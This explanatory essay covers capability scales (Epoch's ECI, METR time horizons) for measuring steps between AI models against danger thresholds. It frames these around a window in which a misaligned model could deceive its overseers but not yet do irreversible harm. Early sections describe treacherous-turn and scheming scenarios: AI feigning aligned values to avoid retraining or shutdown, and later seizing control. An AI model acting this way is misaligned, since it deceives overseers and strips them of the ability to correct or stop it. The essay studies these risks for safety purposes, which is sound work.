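# Common capability scales for comparing steps between AI models with danger thresholds

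## Why model steps and danger thresholds need a common scale

A common capability scale is a single scale for both AI models and the levels of capability that would make them dangerous. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable in existence when it appears, and a generation step is the difference in capability between one frontier model and its successor. A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a specified serious harm becomes possible or a safety rule takes effect. Developers usually express steps in numbers, such as training computation or test scores, but they often define thresholds by describing what a model could do. Steps and thresholds have to be in the same unit before anyone can work out how many steps lie between present models and a threshold, or whether one step could cross two thresholds at once.

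Models may become able to deceive people before they become able to do irreversible harm. If so, there is a range of capability, the deceptive-but-weak window, in which a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could try to deceive its overseers but could not yet do irreversible harm. People could catch such a model and still retrain it or shut it down. They would get this warning only if someone builds a model in that range, and a single step between models that crosses both thresholds would skip it.

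### The two edges of the window

The lower edge is the point at which a model can make a serious attempt at deception. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a system that can deceive, understand its own circumstances and plan strategically has the basic tools for prolonged deception, and the systems of 2025 already showed these building blocks. A model may have one of the three abilities and lack another, so the lower edge is blurred even before anyone measures it.

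At the upper edge, a model could do harm that people can neither prevent nor undo. *Treacherous Turn*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a system's ability to take what it wants by force from its ability to resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. A model might acquire these abilities at different levels of capability, so anyone who defines the upper edge has to specify which one they mean.

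Whether a model falls inside the window depends on the size of the step between generations. If every step is smaller than the window, at least one model must land inside it. A larger step can skip the window, depending on where the previous model was, and take developers from a model too weak to attempt deception to one they cannot stop. The chance of this rises with the size of the step. The answer also depends on which models are counted as successive. A laboratory that tests saved copies of a model partway through training sees smaller steps than the public sees between releases.

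Some safety plans work only if developers can still correct a misaligned model. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers*, for example, proposes that developers of early human-level systems give top priority to safeguards that let them correct course after building a misaligned model.

### The treacherous turn and the reply to it

The worry that there will be no useful warning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2014 he gave the name "treacherous turn" to a sudden change in which an AI system that cooperated while it was weak strikes once it is strong enough to take control. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, divide this scenario into three stages. At low intelligence, the system does only simple tasks, and any difference between its values and human values has no practical effect. At an intermediate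 level, it recognises the difference, understands that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they noticed, and finds that it can pretend to share their values. At a high level, it takes control and stops pretending. The deceptive-but-weak window corresponds roughly to the middle stage.

Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that people who detect misalignment will often shut the system down or modify it, and either response can prevent the system from achieving its goals. A system that understands this has a reason to pretend in order to avoid detection, whether or not its goals are malicious.

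Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubted that the middle stage would go so smoothly. He observed that lies quickly become complicated, and argued that a system with limited resources can learn to have human values more easily than it can learn to fake them. A badly aligned system would therefore misbehave openly before it had learned that people disapproved or how to hide its behavior. Baum and colleagues call this outcome the "sordid stumble".

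Goertzel's stumble happens below the window, since his system gives itself away before it can deceive anyone. A model inside the window can give a later warning if it attempts deception and does it badly, or does it well but still lacks the power to profit. But on Bostrom's account, a competent deceiver may wait, in which case the window contains a model but there is no warning. Warning also depends on how closely people look, because, as Baum and colleagues point out, an unskilled deceiver can succeed against inattentive overseers and a skilled one can fail against careful ones. A model in the window is therefore necessary for this kind of warning but not sufficient.

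The dispute revived in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier replied in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, that there will be more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a LessWrong response, accepts that a weaker system's failed takeover attempt might yield some useful information, but denies that it would give anyone experience with systems strong enough to succeed. Collier answered in the comments that there is a very large range of capability in which AI systems surpass human experts but still cannot take over the world single-handedly.

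Collier's answer is, in effect, that the window is wide. Its width matters relative to the gaps between the particular models that people build and test, because even a smooth trend can leave large gaps. Collier also objected to the idea that a system becomes able to take over at a fixed level of intelligence, arguing that the outcome depends on how other people and other AI systems respond, and on obstacles such as slow laboratory experiments that raw intelligence may not remove. I think that is right as far as it goes, and it means that any figure for the window's upper edge holds only for a stated set of defences.

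### One step in three units

Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the computation of its last one. The model's score on a test rises from 40% to 70%, and the length of task it can finish, measured by the time a skilled person needs, rises from one hour to four, or two doublings. The developer's safety policy has a threshold worded as "can replace a senior researcher". How much of the distance to that threshold has this step covered?

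None of the three numbers shows how close the model is to replacing a senior researcher. The policy does not state how much computation would produce a model that could. Another gain of 30 points would bring the test score to 100%, but a perfect score would not show that the model can do a researcher's job. Task length looks more promising, since reaching a working month, about 160 hours, would take a little over five doublings from four hours. But that calculation assumes that a model able to finish month-long tasks could replace a senior researcher, whose job also includes choosing the tasks.

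Real assessments have the same gap. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research, and that its capabilities were on the expected trendline of improvement. The first judgment concerns the distance to a threshold and the second concerns the size of a step, but together they do not establish how many more steps it would take for a model to match the engineers. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

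Even two quantities that sound alike may need converting. Under Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace of AI progress is one way to cross the threshold. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's criteria, quadrupling the work each person gets done does not double the pace of progress, because of diminishing returns.

### What the numbers measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It can distinguish between models only within a certain range of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%.

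This loss of separation at the top is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the differences between the best models are too small to distinguish from chance and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the best models score about the same but far below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again. The team compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each of 60 benchmarks with the random error expected in the scores. They found nearly half of the benchmarks saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Their index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of these benchmarks may only have stagnated.

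Saturation distorts the apparent size of steps between models. A gain from 95% to 98% may reflect a larger improvement than an earlier gain from 40% to 70%, because the test has few hard questions left to show the improvement. The distortion is worst for models close to a danger threshold, where measuring steps accurately matters most, because those models are the most likely to have saturated the tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on Anthropic's document of the same name, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated.

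Training compute has no such ceiling. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Compute measures an input to training, and the capability of the resulting model also depends on how efficiently the training uses that compute.

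Because compute grows by multiplication, people usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP is the same size on this scale as the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, because each is a factor of ten, even though the second step adds ten times as many FLOP. Task lengths measured in doublings work the same way. However, equal steps on a logarithmic compute scale don't necessarily bring equal gains in capability.

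### Order, distance and ratio

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by the conclusions their numbers support. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, finishing places in a race show that the second runner beat the third, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one object can be described as twice as heavy as another.

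The same number can form a different type of scale depending on what it is used to measure. A FLOP count is a ratio scale for computation, but it can rank models in the wrong order of capability because better methods reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute required to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Similarly, the percentage of correct answers is a ratio scale for questions answered correctly, but at best an ordinal scale for the ability behind the answers.

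A ranking can be fairly reliable even when the distances between its items are not. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how strongly their saturation index depends on the number of test questions, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be an identical order). But when the benchmarks were sorted into five bands, from very low to very high saturation, only 18% stayed in the same band, though most moves were to a neighbouring one. Arguments about the window are vulnerable to this problem because they compare the size of past steps with the width of a range that may lie higher on the scale.

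### Capability as something inferred

A method from education helps put scores from different tests on a common scale. Suppose Ruth scores 80% in one school's mathematics exam and Paul scores 55% in another's. The marks alone do not show who is better at mathematics, because Paul's exam may have been harder. Now suppose forty other pupils sat both exams and averaged 85% on Ruth's and 45% on Paul's. Ruth did worse than this group and Paul did better, so Paul is probably better at mathematics. When shared pupils link enough exams in this way, one can estimate the difficulty of every exam and the ability of every pupil together.

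An AI model's latent capability is an underlying ability that people can't observe directly but infer from a pattern of results. Epoch AI has combined results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way, and the approach underlies its Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares the result to chess ratings, which can put players' skill and puzzles' difficulty on one scale.

That last feature makes the approach attractive for thresholds. If "can replace a senior researcher" were an exam, it would have a difficulty, and we could measure its distance from any model. But linking an exam to the scale requires results from models that have taken it. If every model so far has failed, the results suggest only that the exam is harder than those models can manage, not how much harder.

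The inferred number also may not measure anything. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring from measuring with the example of a mercury thermometer. The height of the column is a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. That understanding is mostly missing for AI benchmarks. When one model gets 86% and another 84% on a broad multiple-choice test, the two-point gap could reflect a difference in general capability, factual knowledge or test-taking skill, or it could be noise. Truong and Koyejo adopt psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict condition that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the results.

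A single capability number relies on the assumption that models differ mainly along one dimension, which Epoch AI calls an over-simplification. A model might be strong at the technical work that serious harm requires but poor at deceiving people, or the reverse. The edges of the window could therefore come in a different order for some models, which would reach the upper edge without having passed the lower one.

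## Indices fitted to pooled benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method of linked exams to AI, treating models as pupils and benchmarks as exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

The method adapts item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that use patterns of success and failure to place test-takers and test items on one scale. An item in IRT is ordinarily a single question, but many AI benchmarks lack results for single questions, so Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as one item and used the average score on it. This let them include far more benchmarks, but it makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

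### The equation

For one model taking one benchmark, the index assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model's expected score is 50%, because C − D is then zero and σ(0) = 1/2.

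The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a short range of capability, and the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope.

Ho and colleagues expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability, except where a test is much too hard or much too easy. They chose the S-shaped curve because they wanted the simplest formula that behaves this way. Other curves would behave similarly in the middle but differently at the ends, so the choice of curve affects any argument that relies on equal intervals.

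Turning the equation round shows how much capability a given rise in score represents. If p is the score as a fraction, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. The number of index points needed for a given rise in score is the increase in log-odds divided by the slope.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

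| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points from a score of 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the log-odds. A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and 80% has log-odds of +1.39, a difference of 2.77. Dividing by 0.08 gives about 35 index points for WeirdML, and dividing by 0.21 gives about 13 for ARC-AGI. The same rise from 20% to 80% therefore represents nearly three times as much progress on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI.

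The size of a percentage point also varies within one benchmark. On WeirdML's curve, going from 40% to 70% takes about 16 index points, while going from 95% to 98% takes about 12, although the score rises only a tenth as much. Saturation causes this distortion, and the equation corrects for it if the curve has the right shape near the top.

Real scores show the same thing. In an early version of its index, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, 5.75 points above o3 at its high setting. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and o3 scored 84%. On the much harder FrontierMath, GPT-5 scored 25% and o3 scored 10%. Someone who looked only at OTIS Mock AIME would have thought GPT-5 was a very minor advance.

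### How shared models link separate tests

LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems. GPT-5 at its high setting scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch AI's early data had no result for either model on the other's test, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. It did much better than LLaMA-65B on GSM8K and much worse than GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME, so it belongs between those two models. The gap between its two scores also shows that OTIS Mock AIME is far harder than GSM8K.

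The distance between the two tests is less certain. The five models in that dataset that had taken both scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores are near the top of one curve and near the bottom of the other, where a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, for example, raising a score from 1% to 3% adds about five index points, and a few lucky answers could produce that difference.

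The index fits all the benchmarks together, so it can use others of intermediate difficulty and need not depend on this one link. Epoch AI added older benchmarks partly to widen the range of difficulties. The scores on these older benchmarks came from developers' own reports, and developers may publish the results that make their models look best. Epoch AI limits this bias by running some tests itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which also publish unfavorable results.

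### Where the zero and the unit come from

Somebody has to choose the scale's zero and unit, because the scores do not determine them. Adding 100 to the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark leaves every difference C − D unchanged, so the equation predicts the same scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the product α(C − D) unchanged, so the predicted scores are again the same.

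Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit of their scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI's published index instead sets the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one index point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

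The anchors are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit equals about 24 points. The paper's value for o3, 2.51, converts to about 147, which is also the score Epoch AI listed for o3 in September 2026.

As with degrees Celsius, the zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores are more meaningful than ratios. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. The claim that these intervals are equal comes from the equation, and fixing the anchors does not test it.

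### How well the first fit worked

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because its scores would do little to link the benchmarks.

They then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares. A computer starts with rough values, predicts every score from them, and adjusts them until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. A mild penalty on large values helped keep the estimates stable. The calculation takes a few seconds. It uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any trend over time in the results cannot have come from an assumption that models improve with time.

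The resulting ranking of models broadly matched users' experience. Ho and colleagues also compared the equation's predicted scores with the actual ones using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. A single number per model therefore accounts for most of the variation on well-covered tests. However, the equation had been fitted to these same scores, and predicting new ones is harder.

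A comparison with models' time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) gives some further support. The capability numbers follow the logarithm of the time horizons with an R² of 0.85. This fit is close enough that the team proposes a formula for converting one into the other.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether they could use the index to detect a sudden speed-up in progress. They generated artificial benchmark scores for a world in which capability began to grow twice as fast, then tried to detect the change from those scores alone. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up together, they detected it within two or three months. But when they generated scores with no speed-up, the method still falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.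 A few unusually large steps in the index are likewise weak evidence that steps have become larger in general.

### The Bayesian version

A least-squares fit produces one best value for each model and no direct measure of how uncertain that value is. In the older version of the index, Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by refitting to resampled data (bootstrapping), and it still did so for the data it used on 1 September 2026. It has since moved to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: the new uncertainty estimates are better justified, and people can compare models with each other directly.

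The new Bayesian version keeps the equation for the expected score and adds a description of how far actual scores stray from it. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1 and so suits scores that cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Each benchmark has its own level of noise, which shrinks towards the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they should miss by 6 points at 90% and by 2 points at 99%. A 5-point miss is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the curve but quite unlikely near the top, whereas least squares gives it the same weight everywhere.

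This makes scores near the ends more influential, which is a problem for perfect scores. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999 before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. A possible reason is in the equation. A score of 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and one of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, a difference of 29 index points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope. One result would never move a model that far, because the fit weighs all the model's scores together and allows for noise. Still, whether one records a perfect score as 99% or 99.9% is a matter of convention, and the models most likely to have perfect scores are the frontier models whose positions matter most.

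The rule for including a model also favours scores from the middle of the curve. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as the one for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If the model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. A very capable model can have many results and still not qualify if it has nearly saturated the tests it took. Placing new frontier models on the scale therefore requires a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

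For each model, the calculation gives a range of plausible capabilities. Epoch AI publishes the average of this range and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. Given the data and the assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the model's capability lies within this interval. The interval does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong, for example because capability has more than one dimension.

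### Why the anchors have no uncertainty

The only reason Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals is that Epoch AI rescales each set of plausible values to put these two models at exactly 130 and 150. Their capabilities are no more certain than those of similar models.

Because the index fixes the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points, uncertainty about the true gap appears in other models' scores instead. If the true gap could be 10% larger or smaller than the best estimate, a model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 170, give or take about 2 points, even if its distance from GPT-5 were known perfectly. The error would be twice as large for a model twice as far above GPT-5.

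In Epoch AI's values from September 2026, which still came from the older method, the intervals widen on both sides of the anchors. GPT-5.1, which is almost level with GPT-5, has an interval of 148.6 to 150.8, a little over 2 points. Claude Fable 5, estimated at 162.5, has an interval of 159.3 to 165.8, more than 6 points. The interval for the original GPT-4, which is below both anchors, is more than 9 points wide. Differences in the amount of data also contribute to the widening. Danger thresholds that today's models have not reached must lie above them on the scale, where the intervals widen.

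Separate intervals for two models are a poor guide to the size of the step between them. GPT-5.5 Pro had an estimate of 161.7 and an interval from 159.0 to 164.9, which overlaps almost completely with that of Claude Fable 5. Some of that uncertainty is common to both models, since an error in the unit would move them up or down together, and it mostly cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The Bayesian version can account for this because each set of plausible values contains a capability for every model, so the step can be calculated within each set to see how much it varies. Comparing a step with the width of the deceptive-but-weak window requires an interval for the step itself, calculated this way.

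### Comparisons with other fitted scales

Comparing the ECI with a scale built from different data tests it more strongly than checking its own fit. One such scale, built from the MESSIER corpus, uses results on individual tasks, whereas the ECI uses benchmark averages. It relies on the Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT, in which tasks differ in difficulty but share one slope. The rank correlation between this scale and the ECI is about 0.84, so they agree on the general order of models but disagree on a fair number of positions. A rank correlation ignores distances, however, so it can't confirm that a ten-point step in one part of the ECI equals a ten-point step in another.

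A paper from August 2026 on a price index for AI addresses the same problem of benchmarks wearing out by using anchor benchmarks, which carry its scale from one generation of tests to the next. This kind of linking usually assumes that a test taken by both older and newer models keeps its difficulty, and sets the difficulty of new tests by comparison with it. The method is transparent, since anyone can see which tests link the scale. Its weakness is that an anchor benchmark may become easier without any change to its questions, for example if they leak into training data. Every later model would then appear more capable than it is, and the error would pass into each new generation of tests. Leaked questions can distort the ECI too, but there the error is spread over dozens of benchmarks, and the link doesn't depend entirely on any single test.

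### One number for several skills

Ho and colleagues found that some models score higher or lower on a benchmark than the equation predicts from their general capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where a model has to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The team took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on programming and Google DeepMind more on images.

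Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar pattern in almost the same data using principal components analysis, a technique for finding the few dimensions along which results vary most. Ho and colleagues report that two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general capability in the index. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

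Two models with the same ECI can therefore be at different distances from the same danger threshold. If the danger depends mainly on programming ability, a Claude model may be closer to the threshold than its ECI indicates.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering that partly address this. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates the model's capability using only the benchmarks from one field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. There is also an index for cybersecurity, which needed additional benchmarks.

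These separate scores are useful for comparing models but not for measuring how fast a field is advancing, because Epoch AI scales them so that each field rises at the same overall pace as the general index. If mathematical ability had grown twice as fast as everything else since 2023, the mathematics index would not show it. The index can still show a single sudden jump, or that a family of models once behind in mathematics has moved ahead.

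A more basic limit is that none of the benchmarks in the founding study measures deception, and only one, Cybench, tests hacking. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. The index can locate the lower edge of the deceptive-but-weak window only if the ability to deceive rises with the abilities these benchmarks cover. That may well be true, but the benchmark scores don't provide evidence for it.

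### Published values change

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so each new result can shift the values of models that nobody has retested. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight, but over a longer period they can be as large as the step between model generations. The value for o3 was 144.3 in the early version of the index and 147.1 in the September 2026 version, with a 90% interval (145.3 to 148.5) that excludes the earlier value.

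Since GPT-5 is an anchor and stayed at about 150, the step from o3 to GPT-5 shrank. It was 5.4 points in the early version (with both models at their high setting), about 3.3 using the numbers in Ho and colleagues' paper, and 2.9 by September 2026. The models were the same throughout, but some of the difference may come from Epoch AI's choice of settings, because the early version listed each reasoning setting separately and the later one gives a single value per model.

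Even the order of the models can change. In the early version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of June 2025 scored almost 4 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its extended-thinking setting. In September 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 1 point below.

More recently, Epoch AI revised its score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. Ordinary refitting as new results arrive could produce a change of this size, since it had already moved o3 by nearly 3 points under the older method. The switch to the Bayesian version could also have this effect. It happened between 1 September and 17 November 2026 and changed how much the index relies on scores near 0% and 100%.

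The revision affects how large the next step between models appears. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is 5 points above Astra's later value and 8 points above its earlier one, but the extra 3 points come from mixing two versions of the index. If a safety rule took effect at an ECI of 168, for example, a revision could also push a model across that threshold without any change in the model. Tying the rule to named models or benchmarks, and recalculating the threshold with every new version of the index, would be safer.

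### Tests that almost every model fails

In this method, the closest equivalent to a danger threshold that models have not yet reached is a benchmark that is too hard for current models. The index gives such benchmarks a difficulty, and in the founding study the hardest were well above the best models of the time. Ho and colleagues thought these difficulties were probably too high. The newest benchmarks had few high scores, so most of the data came from the flat bottom of the curve, where the fit tends to overestimate difficulty.

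Under this equation, a low score reveals little about a test's difficulty. If the best model gets 2% on a new test, the log-odds are −3.9, so the test's difficulty exceeds the model's capability by 3.9 divided by the test's slope. That distance is about 19 index points, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, if the slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's, and about 49 points if it is as shallow as WeirdML's. One score cannot determine the slope, and a handful of scores between 0% and 2% would hardly do better. The Bayesian version therefore assumes that the new benchmark's slope is broadly similar to those of the others. That is sensible for another mathematics test, but much less so for a test that stands in for a danger threshold, which may have little in common with the benchmarks already in the index. The estimate becomes firm only once models score well into the middle of the curve,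 by which time they have covered most of the distance it was meant to measure.

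## Scales based on how long tasks take people

The Epoch Capabilities Index cannot reliably estimate the difficulty of a test that almost every model fails, because it infers difficulty from the models' own scores. Timing people avoids this problem, because we can measure how long a task takes them before any model can do it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, used this idea to build a scale that gives each model a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

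A time horizon of two hours measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages by ratio, so one hour and four hours average to two. If a task has no reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the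 task.

METR then runs the model about six times on each of the same tasks, with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

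chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Closely related tasks count for less, so sixteen variants of one task together have the weight of four unrelated tasks.

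The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same curve. For 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a slope of about 0.81, and the slope gives the rest of the curve:

| Time the task takes people | GPT-5's expected success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
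| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

This is the ECI's item response equation, with ln h as the model's capability C and ln t as the task's difficulty D. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, describe the method in these terms in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The important difference is that METR bases D on how long tasks take people. A smaller difference is that the slope varies by model in METR's formula and by benchmark in the ECI.

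### Why steps are counted in doublings

Only the difference between ln h and ln t affects the chance of success, so doubling a model's horizon has the same effect as halving the length of every task. If GPT-5's successor had twice the horizon and the same slope, it would do 16-hour tasks as well as GPT-5 did 8-hour ones, and its success on them would rise from 17% to 26%. This holds wherever the model starts, so going from one hour to two is the same step on this scale as going from eight hours to sixteen. (Whether a doubled horizon means doubled capability is a separate question.)

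All this assumes that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Their predictions of held-out results improved when they let the relation between time and difficulty curve, while keeping it the same for every model. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly harder for AI. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

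GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the later doublings took smaller gains in capability. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to a straight line again, which supports using the scale for more recent steps, at least up to the task lengths where METR has enough tasks to check.

### The 2025 result and the 2026 revision

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the scale in March. They combined three sets of tasks that nobody could otherwise have compared. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set had 66 software steps that take 1 to 30 seconds each, and the hardest, RE-Bench, had research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. A third set, HCAST, supplied most of the rest. The best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of around 50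 minutes. The frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024.

In January 2026, METR replaced this suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR changed 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, and the total rose from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

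The estimated pace of progress depends on the suite and on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figure since 2019 barely changed in the revision, but METR had kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, which falls between the last two rows of the table.

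The new tasks made old models look weaker and recent ones look stronger. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between these two models therefore grew from 4.0 doublings on the old suite to 5.9 on the new one. METR had also switched the software it used to run the tests, but found that this accounted for only a small part of the changes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

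That is a large change in the measured distance between two models that had not changed. METR's intervals allow for it, since they show how much the estimate might move with a fresh set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals. But someone who used the old estimates without their intervals would have been wrong by almost two doublings.

### Where the tasks run out

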